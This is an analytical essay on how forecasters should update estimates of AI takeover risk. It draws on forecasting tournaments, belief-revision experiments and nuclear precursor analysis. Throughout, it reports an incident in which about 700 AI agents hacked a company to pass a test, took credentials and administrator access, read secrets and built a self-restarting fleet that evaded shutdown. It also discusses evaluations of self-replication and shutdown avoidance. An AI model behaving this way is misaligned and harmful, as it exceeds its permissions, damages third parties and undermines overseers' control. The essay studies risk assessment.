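The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to Hadshar, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts argued in teams over four stages, and the organisers gave prizes for good written arguments. Forecasts for distant dates such as 2100 could not be scored in time, so the organisers rewarded people who correctly predicted what the other participants would say.

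Superforecasters and AI experts still disagreed widely after months of argument. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 2.13% and 12%.

Different expectations about AI progress explain only part of this gap. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median forecast rose from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%, so the experts' median was still six times the superforecasters'.

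Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of extinction risk. The top fifth of superforecasters had a median of 0.088%, and the top fifth of experts 0.24%. But the superforecasters owed their higher scores to predicting one another, and they are a small community whose members talk a lot, so the pattern may not mean that better forecasters worry less.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked the tournament's forecasts on 38 questions that had answers by mid-year. The superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Both had underestimated AI progress. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters had given a 9.7% chance to the benchmark results that AI systems later achieved. Superforecasters had also expected AI to win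 gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts had expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025.

The groups tied overall, so their record is no reason to prefer 3% to 0.38%. But both groups have reason to raise their estimates, because AI has progressed faster than they expected and both had said they would worry more if powerful AI arrived by 2070.

### Eight weeks with the other side

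Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that participants had not engaged enough with the other side's arguments. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports on 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group in which they had to summarise each other's views.

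A sceptical group and a concerned group estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason their estimates differed.

Even these small changes had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because politicians and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another lowered their estimate of catastrophe from 65% to 55%, partly because they had come to think that AI might take over without wiping people out. Their estimate of takeover may therefore not have fallen.

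On a call, one sceptic brought up how their forecast might change in future. They guessed that there was a 50% chance they would revise it within seven years, and that any revision would almost certainly be upward. They then realised that their current forecast must be too low, and multiplied it by ten before any new evidence arrived. They had been making the mistake Carlsmith describes, which is expecting to raise a forecast later without raising it now.

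### Scoring a question by expected belief change

The participants' main task was to find "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates for 2100. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas, and the organisers turned the best into precise questions. For each one, participants estimated the chance that the event would happen and the chance of catastrophe if it did. The organisers then calculated the chance of catastrophe if it did not, since the two estimates, weighted by the likelihood of each outcome, must average to the current one.

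They then scored each question by how much its answer should improve a person's forecast. A forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Ana, the hypothetical forecaster who puts takeover at 10%, scores log₁₀(0.1) = −1 if a takeover happens and log₁₀(0.9) = −0.046 if it doesn't. Given her own probabilities, her expected score is −0.141. Perfect foresight would score zero, so no question could raise her expected score by more than 0.141.

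For an event C, with p as the current estimate, the expected gain is

gain = P(C) × D(estimate if C) + P(not C) × D(estimate if not C)

where D(q) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) measures how far a new estimate q is from p.

Ana gave an incident a 33% chance, and would go to 18.2% if it happened and 6.0% if it didn't. Her expected gain is 0.0074, or 5.3% of the maximum. Compare that with an event so alarming that it would take her to 90%, but which she thinks has only a 1 in 1,000 chance:

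| What Ana would learn | Chance of "yes" | Estimate if yes | Estimate if no | Share of maximum gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an incident happens | 33% | 18.2% | 6.0% | 5.3% |
| Whether the very alarming event happens | 0.1% | 90% | 9.9% | 0.5% |
| Whether a takeover happens | 10% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The alarming event scores about a tenth as much as the incident because Ana will almost certainly learn only that it didn't happen. A question can therefore score badly even though the event it describes should change minds dramatically if it happened. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events "red flags" and list them separately.

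### How little the best question would settle

The question that would most reduce the disagreement between the groups was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can devise effective strategies for copying themselves, acquiring resources, and avoiding being shut down "in the wild".

Learning whether an evaluator had found the abilities would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents. One such pair, under the aliases Blake and Yael, began with risk estimates of 0.2% and 22.9%. If an evaluator found the abilities, Blake would rise to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, widening the gap. If no evaluator did, the gap would narrow, almost entirely because Yael would drop to 19.4% while Blake stayed just under 0.2%. They thought the second result more likely, so on average they could expect the gap of 22.7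 points to shrink by about one point.

Other people's opinions mattered more to both groups than most events did. Among the questions with answers by 2030, the most informative for the sceptics was whether the median superforecaster would come to put the probability of extinction from AI at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say that their estimates had halved. If at least three said so, the median concerned participant would drop from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's estimate would not change. Paul Christiano is one of the five, and his warning in September 2026 does not suggest that his estimate has halved.

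Changing your mind because people you trust have changed theirs makes some sense, since they usually have a reason. But a group can be slow to respond to an incident if all its members wait to see what the others do.

### Would the events of 2026 count?

The July incident narrowly fails to meet the conditions in the evaluator question. The agents clearly acquired resources, including login credentials and administrator access. The question requires only that models be able to make detailed plans that would work, not that they have already copied themselves. But the July agents could not start new agents, and nobody has confirmed that they copied a model's weights.

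Whether the agents evaded shutdown depends on how strictly one reads the phrase. A lenient judge might count the self-restarting fleet they built at Hugging Face as evasion, but both companies shut the agents down once staff responded.

An incident can't settle the question by itself, because an evaluator must also draw the conclusion. METR judged in its May 2026 report that agents could not withstand a determined effort to shut them down, so the question probably remains open, with four years left.

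An event can change a forecast without meeting a question's criteria, because it makes a later "yes" more likely. The median sceptic gave the evaluator question a 1% chance of a yes, which would raise their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1%. If an event raised this sceptic's chance of a yes by 2030 to 30%, and the conditional estimates still held, the new risk estimate should be 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 0.1% = 0.37%, almost four times the old one.

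A less prominent question fits the July incident much better: whether developers would try to disable or destroy an AI system that showed "power-seeking behavior" if it had cost at least $10 million. Behaviours that count include hacking on its own initiative, taking large amounts of computing power and getting round its developers' attempts to restrain it. OpenAI stopped using the main model behind the attack and put it in secure storage. A judge could object that storing a model doesn't disable it for good, and OpenAI has not published what the model cost, but the answer is probably yes.

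The groups' median answers to these and two related questions were:

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics' chance of it | Sceptics' estimate if it happens | Concerned group's chance of it | Concerned group's estimate if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator finds all three abilities | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| Developer tries to disable a power-seeking model | 5% | 0.2% | 30% | 30% |
| AI causes over 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage within three days | 3% | 0.25% | 17% | 32% |
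| AI causes two disasters, the second much larger | 0.25% | 1.3% | 5% | 17% |

Before any of these events, the median estimate was 0.1% among sceptics and 25% among concerned participants. The typical sceptic had said that an attempt to disable a power-seeking model, which the July incident may have been, would double their estimate. The typical concerned participant had said it would raise theirs by about a fifth. These changes imply likelihood ratios of roughly 2 and 1.3, close to those of the hypothetical Ana and Ben.

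Those answers are a useful check on anyone who now says the incident multiplied their estimate by ten, but they don't show that person is wrong. The question's wording would also cover a single AI system that opened a bank account without permission, so participants in 2023 were estimating the effect of a range of possible events, most of them much milder than an attack by 700 agents.

### Whether people do what they said they would

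In one clear case, participants in the collaboration did not follow their own forecasts. Concerned participants often said that particular government policies would hardly change their estimates. But during the same two months, several lowered their estimates because governments and the public were paying attention to AI risk, one from 60% to 30%. They may have been responding to a general change in attitudes, which questions about specific policies could not capture.

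The stated forecasts were also unstable. Participants answered most questions in about ten minutes and spent around an hour on only four. For the two escalating disasters, the concerned group's median estimate of catastrophe was 37% after ten minutes and 17% after an hour, so the disasters went from sharply raising the group's estimate to slightly lowering it. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. The sceptics' answer to the evaluator question rose from 0.25% to 1% with more time and slightly different wording. With only 11 people in each group, the median can move a lot when one or two people change their answers.

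People may also imagine different events when they read the same words. On reading that a model might evade shutdown, a sceptic may picture a technicality and a worried person a system resisting a government. One sceptic, under the alias James, pointed out that models might have the three abilities only in a "Yes, but only barely" form, and that finding them would lead people to build better safeguards. Some concerned participants similarly said that a positive finding would reassure them a little, because it would show that evaluators were catching problems in time. This helps explain why the concerned group's median given a positive finding is no higher than its initial median.

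For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about which events would change their minds, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then made forecasts on these questions, and the researchers compared some of them with popular AI questions from forecasting sites. The new questions that would be resolved by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The highest-scoring question, at 6.3% of the maximum score, was about AI causing deaths on a large scale and people failing to respond effectively. One version of a question about disabling a power-seeking model, with a deadline of 2050, scored 1.6%. Superforecasters cared most about concrete harm, while experts also gave weight to whether developers had succeeded in aligning AI systems.

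McCaslin and colleagues suggest waiting until questions begin to resolve in 2030, then checking whether forecasters change their estimates as they said they would. The July incident makes an earlier check possible. The institute could ask the 22 participants in the 2023 collaboration whether they think the question about disabling a model now has an answer, and what they now believe about the risk. It could compare each person's reply with their forecast from three years before, though the groups are too small to support broad conclusions about experts in general.

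## Experiments and tournaments: how people revise probabilities

Nobody knows how much the July incident should have changed estimates of takeover risk, so nobody can measure how far people's revisions were from the correct size. Psychologists avoid this problem by running experiments in which they control the strength of the evidence, such as chips drawn from a bag or cards from a deck. They can then compare people's answers with those from Bayes' rule.

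### Weak and strong evidence

In the 1960s, the psychologist Ward Edwards began research on how people revise probabilities. In his best-known example, one bag holds 700 red chips and 300 blue ones, and another holds 300 red and 700 blue. An experimenter picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. Most people put the chance that the bag is the mostly red one at 70–80%, but the correct answer is 97%. Edwards's *Conservatism in human information processing* (1968) describes people as "conservative processors of fallible information", who change their opinions in the right direction but not by enough.

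In *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, Phillips and Edwards (1966) ran three experiments and found that the shortfall shrank as each piece of evidence became less informative, but stayed the same whatever probability people started from.

Augenblick and colleagues, whose finding about weak and strong signals came up earlier, tested evidence so weak that the error reversed. They told 500 people online that a computer had picked a green or a purple deck, each equally likely, and showed them the mix of diamonds and spades in both. Participants saw one card from the chosen deck and estimated the chance that it was the green one. When the card should have moved them from 50% to about 64%, they got it right on average. They moved too little after stronger cards and too far after weaker ones, and they treated the very weakest cards as if they were twice as strong as they were.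 A simple formula fits the results:

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

Strength here is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The table applies the formula to someone who starts with a 10% estimate of takeover. The result is only a rough guide, because participants in these rounds always started from 50%.

| True likelihood ratio | Ratio people act on | Correct new estimate | Estimate people would reach |
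|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 1.09 | 10.4% | 10.8% |
| 1.2 (Ben) | 1.27 | 11.8% | 12.4% |
| 2 (Ana) | 1.95 | 18.2% | 17.8% |
| 9 | 5.0 | 50% | 36% |
| 20 | 7.6 | 69% | 46% |

If forecasters behave like these participants, they will make only small errors in judging an incident as informative as Ana thinks the July attack was. The participants made their large errors when the evidence was very strong, by changing their minds too little.

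*Errors in probabilistic reasoning and judgment biases* (Benjamin, 2019), a survey of earlier research, concludes that people overwhelmingly tend to infer too little from evidence. But Augenblick and colleagues point out that none of the more than 500 experimental treatments it lists used evidence so weak that it would move a person from 50% to less than 60%. Most news about AI is probably weaker than the evidence in those experiments, so they are a poor guide to how people react to it.

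The same pattern appears where people have a lot of money at stake. Augenblick and colleagues studied more than five million transactions on a sports betting exchange, along with prices of options on the American stock market. Prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and a typical day's news revealed little about it, and too little when the outcome was near. A takeover by 2040 or 2100 is a very distant outcome, so forecasters who follow the news every day are likely to overreact to much of it.

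When participants saw three cards together, however, they paid too little attention to the number of cards. Someone who overreacts to each small incident of the summer might therefore still underestimate their combined significance, if the incidents are independent.

### Striking evidence and reliable evidence

Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky offered another explanation for why people sometimes infer too much from evidence and sometimes too little. They argued that people attend to how extreme the evidence looks (its "strength") and neglect how reliable it is (its "weight"). For instance, a glowing letter of recommendation impresses readers even if its writer hardly knew the candidate. Griffin and Tversky published the theory in 1992, and a draft in Tversky (1990), *Decision Under Conflict*, describes the experiments.

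In one experiment, 16 Stanford students imagined spinning a coin that lands on one side three times out of five, and had to judge from a series of spins whether that side was heads. In a second, 40 students also received the probability that the coin favoured heads before they saw any spins. In a third, 50 students had to decide which of two types of coin they had. One type lands heads 60% of the time, and the researchers varied how often the other type does.

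| Spins the students saw | What else they knew | Correct probability | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 heads, 0 tails | Either side equally likely | 77% | 85% |
| 10 heads, 7 tails | Either side equally likely | 77% | 59.5% |
| 19 heads, 14 tails | Either side equally likely | 88% | 60% |
| 5 heads, 5 tails | 10% chance beforehand of favouring heads | 10% | 22.5% |
| 7 heads, 3 tails | 10% chance beforehand of favouring heads | 36% | 60% |
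| 7 heads, 5 tails | The other type lands heads 50% of the time | 54% | 55% |
| 7 heads, 5 tails | The other type lands heads 25% of the time | 95% | 65% |

Three heads in a row and ten heads out of 17 are equally good evidence, but the students found the first far more convincing. Overall, the share of heads influenced them nearly six times as much as the number of spins, although the two should have counted equally. This helps explain Edwards's results, because his participants usually saw large samples that did not look extreme.

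The theory doesn't perfectly fit the card experiment. Three heads in a row should move a person to 77%, and the students inferred too much from them. But 77% is well above the 64% at which Augenblick and colleagues' participants began to infer too little. How the evidence looks apparently matters as well as its overall strength.

The July attack looks extreme, but nearly all of the 700 agents were copies of one model, so they amount to far fewer than 700 independent examples of AI models in general. If Griffin and Tversky's theory is right, people will tend to generalise too far from these agents and give too little weight to large, unremarkable samples, such as the 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access that Anthropic had Claude review.

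In the second experiment, the students should have stayed at 10%, because five heads and five tails contain no information about which side the coin favours, but their median answer was 22.5%. Anyone with a low estimate of takeover risk could make a similar mistake. Forecasters who go from 10% to 22% after an incident may have learned something important, or they may just have stopped paying attention to their reasons for saying 10%. Tversky's draft cites earlier work in which experts made the same kind of mistake as the students, even when they were paid for accuracy.

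In the third experiment, the students mostly looked at how well the spins fitted the coin they had in mind, and neglected how well the spins fitted the alternative. Ana and Ben disagreed about how likely the July incident would have been under the alternative, that no takeover is coming. Someone who makes the students' mistake, and notices only that the attack fits a takeover story, will raise their estimate too far if such attacks are also common when no takeover is coming, and not far enough if they are very rare in that case.

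### Ease of recall

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. In a classic experiment, Tversky and Daniel Kahneman read people lists of men's and women's names. Some lists had 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and in others the sexes were reversed. Of 99 people asked whether the list contained more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names.

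People asked to think of what AI agents do unsupervised will remember the Hugging Face attack before any of the millions of runs in which nothing happened. Availability, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, may also have made people too calm before July, when they had no memorable example of agents breaking into a company. A rise in an estimate after July could therefore correct an old error, introduce a new one, or do some of both.

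The evidence that vivid descriptions persuade people more than dry ones is weaker. Benjamin notes that an early review of the research found it unconvincing, although many people assume the effect is real. It would therefore be hasty to dismiss someone's new estimate just because they had read the agents' messages. Benjamin also mentions hindsight bias, which makes people overestimate how much they and others knew before an event. People who say in September that they expected the attack may sincerely misremember what they thought in June.

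### Near misses

A near miss can make people feel safer or less safe, depending on how they interpret it. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, define near misses as events in which chance helped prevent a failure. They argue that managers tend to count them as successes and so feel safer afterwards.

In their first study, participants rated the manager of a space project whose decisions led to a success, a failure, or a near miss in which only luck prevented failure. Both students and people who worked for NASA rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one, and much higher than the one who failed. In further experiments, participants who learned of earlier near misses chose a riskier option than those who did not.

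Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the risk people feel from the probability they would calculate, and suggest that near misses mainly lower the felt risk. If so, a survey of probabilities could miss the effect. After a harmless incident, a company's staff might give the same estimate of danger as before but be more willing to carry on.

OpenAI's decision to resume hacking tests on 7 July, despite the warning signs staff had seen, fits this description. However, commercial pressure or misunderstanding could also explain it, and the published timeline does not show how much danger anyone felt.

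Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. The pattern appeared in decisions about evacuating a house before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water, and among people with varying experience of the hazard.

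The July incident supports both readings:

| A disaster that did not occur | A disaster that almost happened |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face locked the agents out within days | Most of the agents had already stopped, for reasons nobody can explain |
| The only customer assets they reached were test solutions | They had administrator access across several clusters of machines |
| OpenAI's staff shut down the agents on 19 July within hours of an alert | By then agents had read 956 secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool |
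| The agents wanted to pass a test | Agents with another goal could have used the same access |

Cotra's post takes the second view, while Tyler Cowen, as Scott Alexander understands him, takes the first. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) adds a third. It calls the attack both a security incident and days of sustained, coordinated work, and describes an experiment inspired by asking what such agents could do if people gave them a worthwhile problem. All three views fit the same facts, so a forecaster's estimate may depend partly on whose account they read first.

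Which reading is correct depends on what prevented a worse outcome and whether it would do so again, not on the psychology. OpenAI's response to the alert on 19 July is reassuring because it might work next time. The unexplained halt of most of the agents on 12 July is much less reassuring.

A single harmless outcome is weak evidence of safety. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that 1% or 10% of such incidents would turn into a catastrophe, for an average of 5.5%. One harmless incident should lower that average only to 5.3%, while twenty independent ones would lower it to about 2.2%. People who feel much safer after one harmless incident are therefore giving it too much weight.

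*Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events* (Kirshner, 2021) attributes risky decisions after near misses to neglect of base rates, the same error that Griffin and Tversky's students made. It draws on a theory that people neglect base rates more when they think about a case in concrete detail. This weakens the argument that the investigators' estimates deserve extra trust. They know more about the July agents than anyone else, but spending days on one case may have made it harder for them to keep ordinary cases in mind.

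### How political experts explained their failures

Most of these experiments used people with no reputation to protect. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics, and published the results in a 2005 book. He asked some of them beforehand how likely various events were if their own view of the world was right, and how likely if a rival view was right. Those answers implied how far they should change their minds later. Experts whose forecasts failed mostly changed their minds much less than their earlier answers implied.

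Some of these experts defended their predictions by saying that they had only got the timing wrong, or that a shock nobody could have foreseen had intervened. Others said that their prediction had almost come true. Those who had expected Soviet hardliners to hold on to power could point out that the coup of August 1991 might have succeeded with more competent plotters, and those who had expected Canada to break up could point to Quebec's 1995 referendum, which the separatists lost by about one percentage point.

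Such arguments are sometimes correct, since the referendum really was close. Tetlock's evidence of bias is that experts found "almost" much more persuasive when it defended their own theory. This bias complicates the near-miss research, which suggests that people should think more about what nearly happened. A pessimist whose predicted catastrophe has not happened can keep their original view by saying that one almost happened in July, and a sceptic who thought agents would never do such a thing can keep theirs by calling the attack an outlier.

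Cotra used "more than half way" to explain why she had changed her mind, so it is harder to dismiss as a defence of an earlier forecast, though the comparison could still be inaccurate.

### Small steps in a forecasting tournament

Tetlock later helped run the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) used the project's records to study how good forecasters change their minds. It covered 515 people and 481 questions about world events, and half of the questions stayed open for less than 81 days. Forecasters could revise their probabilities at any time.

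To measure accuracy, the tournament used the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, it is 2 × (1 − p)², where p is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Zero is perfect, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.5. Atanasov and colleagues divided the forecasters by how often they revised their forecasts and by how much:

| Pattern of revisions | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
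| Small and frequent | 0.292 |
| Large and frequent | 0.374 |
| Small and infrequent | 0.394 |
| Large and infrequent | 0.432 |

The average forecaster made two forecasts per question, including the first, and typically changed their estimate by 20 percentage points. Superforecasters made about five forecasts and changed their estimates by 11 points. Forecasters who often re-entered the same number tended to be less accurate.

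The study shows that people should not have limited themselves to small changes after July. When the researchers shrank everyone's revisions by up to 30%, final forecasts became as much as 4% less accurate. About 65% of forecasters would have done better with larger revisions. People who moved in small steps did well mainly because their first forecasts were already good and needed little correction. Frequent revisers started out no better than others but improved as they took in new information.

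A large jump therefore suggests that the earlier forecast may have been poor, but it is weak evidence against the new one. For example, one Effective Altruism Forum author went from 3.38% to 17.42%, mostly by changing method.

The study has two other limits when applied to takeover forecasts. An 11-point step is moderate for someone at 50%, but would more than triple an estimate of 5%. Atanasov and colleagues warn that their results may not apply where large shifts are common, as in sport, where one event can decide a match, or in drug trials, which release a few very informative results. News about AI agents may arrive more like drug trial results, since the public heard little for months and then received two long reports on the same day.

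### Experiments about AI risk

In 2026 several research groups studied how people's views of AI risk change when they read or hear about it. The most relevant numbers come from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), which surveyed people before and after a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. Respondents estimated how likely AI is to cause extinction or severe disempowerment if its development continues unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median rose from 50% to 70%.

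For one person, that change would need a likelihood ratio of 2.3, slightly more than Ana gives the July incident, although there had been only a talk and a discussion. The audience may have heard good arguments for the first time. But they had chosen to come, they answered soon after listening to an advocate, and no comparison group heard a different talk. The study also doesn't show whether the new estimates lasted.

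*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) uses a stronger design. Participants gave their views on subjects including loss of human control, read a randomly assigned briefing on AI risks, and answered again. Some of the briefings described AI in human terms. This design can test part of the dispute over whether journalists should call agents "rogue", because it separates the effect of the wording from the effect of the subject.

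The survey in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) presented uses of AI in two ways. In one, participants read only about the use, imagined something that could go wrong and estimated its likelihood. In the other, they read about a particular failure and estimated its likelihood. The comparison could reveal dangers that people don't think of for themselves. It is less useful for measuring whether describing a failure makes it seem more likely, because the two sets of answers concern different events.

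*RiskLens* (2026) comes closer to studying how specialists learn from incidents. Its 21 participants, most with at least three years' experience in AI or related fields, drew a diagram of how they would assess a product's risks, then reviewed past AI incidents and could revise the diagram. The revisions can show which new dangers people notice, but they can't be converted into changes in probability.

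None of these four studies measured how news of a real incident affects estimates of takeover risk. The experiment on LEAP's experts proposed earlier would help measure this.

### From card decks to takeover

Experts may make smaller errors than students. In the card experiment, people who did better on a short reasoning test made smaller errors with both weak and strong evidence, and everyone improved with practice. In the forecasting tournament, about an hour of training in probability improved accuracy by 8–10%. But expertise in a subject is not enough to prevent overconfidence, which researchers have found in doctors, lawyers, engineers and security analysts, among other professionals (Griffin and Tversky, 2002, *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*). Weather forecasters are an exception, and they find out almost immediately whether they were right.

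Researchers who estimate takeover risk get no such feedback on their main question, but they could get it on related ones, such as whether another company will report an attack by its AI agents within six months. A good record on these questions would show skill at judging incidents, though not necessarily at judging what incidents imply about a takeover.

The most important difference from the laboratory is that participants there know how strong the evidence is, or can work it out, for example by counting the diamonds in each deck of cards. Nobody can count how often AI agents would attack a company if no takeover were to follow, and a mistake about that chance can easily matter more than the biases in the experiments. If Ana combined her two probabilities as badly as the average participant, she would reach 17.8% instead of the correct 18.2%. If she put the chance of the incident without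 a takeover at 0.15 when it was really 0.3, she would reach 31%.

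## Nuclear power, spaceflight and floods: estimates after accidents and near misses

Nuclear engineers also have to estimate the risk of accidents that have hardly ever happened. But they can count how often a pump fails to start or a backup generator breaks down, and use those counts to calculate how close an event came to a meltdown.

In 1978 an expert committee urged the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to study precursors, events that complete part of a known path to an accident. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

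### How the NRC grades an event

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the procedure. Plant operators report faults and emergency shutdowns, and a contractor screens out about 85% of the reports as too minor. Analysts assess the rest with a fault model of the plant, which maps how equipment failures and human errors can combine to damage the reactor core and gives each failure a probability.

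The analysts take the event as given. They mark whatever broke as failed and leave everything else at its normal failure probability, even if it worked on the day, because it could have failed. They allow for repairs the crew could have made, then calculate the chance that all the remaining barriers would fail, which is called the conditional core damage probability. If a fault was found without having set off an emergency, they calculate how much it raised the chance of core damage while it was present.

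The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission generally counts an event as a precursor if the estimated probability that it would lead to core damage is at least 1 in a million, and as a "significant" precursor if that probability is at least 1 in 1,000. It reports significant precursors to Congress.

The most recent near miss on the NRC's list dates from February 2002, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The nozzles on the lid of the reactor vessel had cracked, and the lid had deteriorated. If the lid had given way, cooling water would have poured out. Debris could then have clogged the drain of the emergency system meant to replace the water, and that system's high-pressure pumps might have failed. The NRC calculated that these faults had added 6 in 1,000, or about 1 in 170, to the chance of core damage.

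The NRC's summary gives only the total. The numbers below are invented to match it and show how the faults combine:

| State of the plant | Chance the lid gives way | Chance emergency cooling then fails | Chance of core damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything sound | 0.0005 | 0.01 | 0.000005 |
| Only the cooling system faulty | 0.0005 | 0.06 | 0.00003 |
| Only the lid faulty | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
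| Both faulty | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.006 |

Together, the two faults add almost six times as much risk as they would separately, so the analysts assess everything that was wrong at the time in one calculation. Someone who judged OpenAI's missing filters, its exposed package server and its staff's slow response one by one could likewise underestimate the July incident.

### What a record of precursors shows

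The sum of these probabilities is roughly the number of accidents to expect. The NRC lists 29 significant precursors from 1974 to 1979, leaving out Three Mile Island, and their probabilities add up to 0.95. American power plants had one meltdown in those six years. The probabilities of the 16 significant precursors since 1980 add up to 0.06, and American plants have had no meltdown in that time.

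The match for the 1970s is partly luck. Almost three-quarters of the total comes from two events, a fire at Browns Ferry in 1975 (0.4) and an instrument failure at Rancho Seco in 1978 (0.3). Analysts also made these calculations with hindsight. But the fall since 1980 is too large for those two events to explain, and analysts could detect it without waiting for more meltdowns. Most precursors are much milder, and the NRC documented 138 of all grades in a single decade.

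An event with a low grade is still dangerous if its cause remains. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, an event the NRC later graded at 1 in 1,000. In March 1979 the same kind of failure helped cause the meltdown at Three Mile Island.

### What "half way" would require

Davis-Besse shows that a plant can be "half way" to an accident and still be unlikely to have one. A government study in 1975 put the normal risk of core damage at about 5 in 100,000 per reactor per year. The faults multiplied that risk by about 120, raising it to about 1 in 170. Another factor of about 170 would have made core damage certain, so the plant was roughly half way there on a logarithmic scale.

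Grading the July attack, which Cotra put at more than half way to a takeover, as the NRC grades a reactor event would take several things that don't yet exist:

| What the analysis needs | At a reactor | For the July incident |
|---|---|---|
| An end point | Core damage | Takeover, which people define differently |
| A fault model | A model of accident sequences at each plant | Cotra's outline of one path, without probabilities |
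| A list of barriers | Pumps, valves, backup power, crew | Access controls, monitoring, staff, outside victims and governments, but no agreed list |
| Failure rates | Decades of tests and operation | A few red-team exercises and tests on old records |
| Shared causes of failure | Partly modelled | Mostly unknown |
| Chance of recovery | Estimates of what the crew could repair | A handful of cases, such as the shutdown on 19 July |

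Failure rates are easiest to measure for the early barriers. A company could run unannounced drills in which a red team plays a group of rogue agents, and count how often staff fail to notice. Showing with 95% confidence that staff miss fewer than 1 in 100 would take about 300 drills with no misses. No drill can measure how often governments would fail to stop an AI system that already controls a company.

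The NRC avoids a similar difficulty by estimating the probability of core damage, which does not always harm the public. At Three Mile Island, for example, the core was damaged but very little radiation escaped. Evaluators could likewise choose an end point short of takeover, such as a hidden deployment that survives for a month. Suppose that, once agents had administrator access on 19 July, there was a 20% chance that staff would miss the alert and a 10% chance that nothing else would then expose the agents within a month. The conditional probability of reaching that end point would be 2%. People could dispute either number and then test it, but they would still disagree about how often such a deployment leads to a takeover.

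### Counting accidents or modelling plants

Even with good fault models, nuclear experts disagree about how often meltdowns happen. The 1975 study estimated 5 core melts per 100,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for a year), with an upper bound of 30. After Three Mile Island, engineers improved their models, and a 1990 study of five American plants gave an average of about 9. An industry estimate in 2008 was 2.

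The historical rate of core melts looks much higher than the 1975 prediction. In *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012) count ten core melts in about 14,500 reactor-years, including those in early experimental reactors, or 69 per 100,000 reactor-years. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, the engineers Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) count only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, which gives 20 per 100,000, four times the 1975 prediction.

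For a fleet of 400 reactors, past events suggest one major accident every 25 years, while plant models suggest one every 2,500 years (Bizet and Lévêque, 2016, *Bayesian and non Bayesian assessments of the risks of nuclear accidents*).

Both methods have a known bias. Counting past accidents treats a reactor from 1960 as being as safe as a modern one. Plant models include only the failures that engineers have thought of. Benjamin and colleagues point out that the 1975 study left out the poor control-room instruments that turned Three Mile Island into a meltdown, and that no risk analysis then in use covered the operators' errors at Chernobyl. They conclude that the true risk in 1975 was probably 4 to 10 times the study's figure. Estimates of takeover risk that multiply the probabilities of the steps along a single path likewise leave out paths that nobody has thought of.

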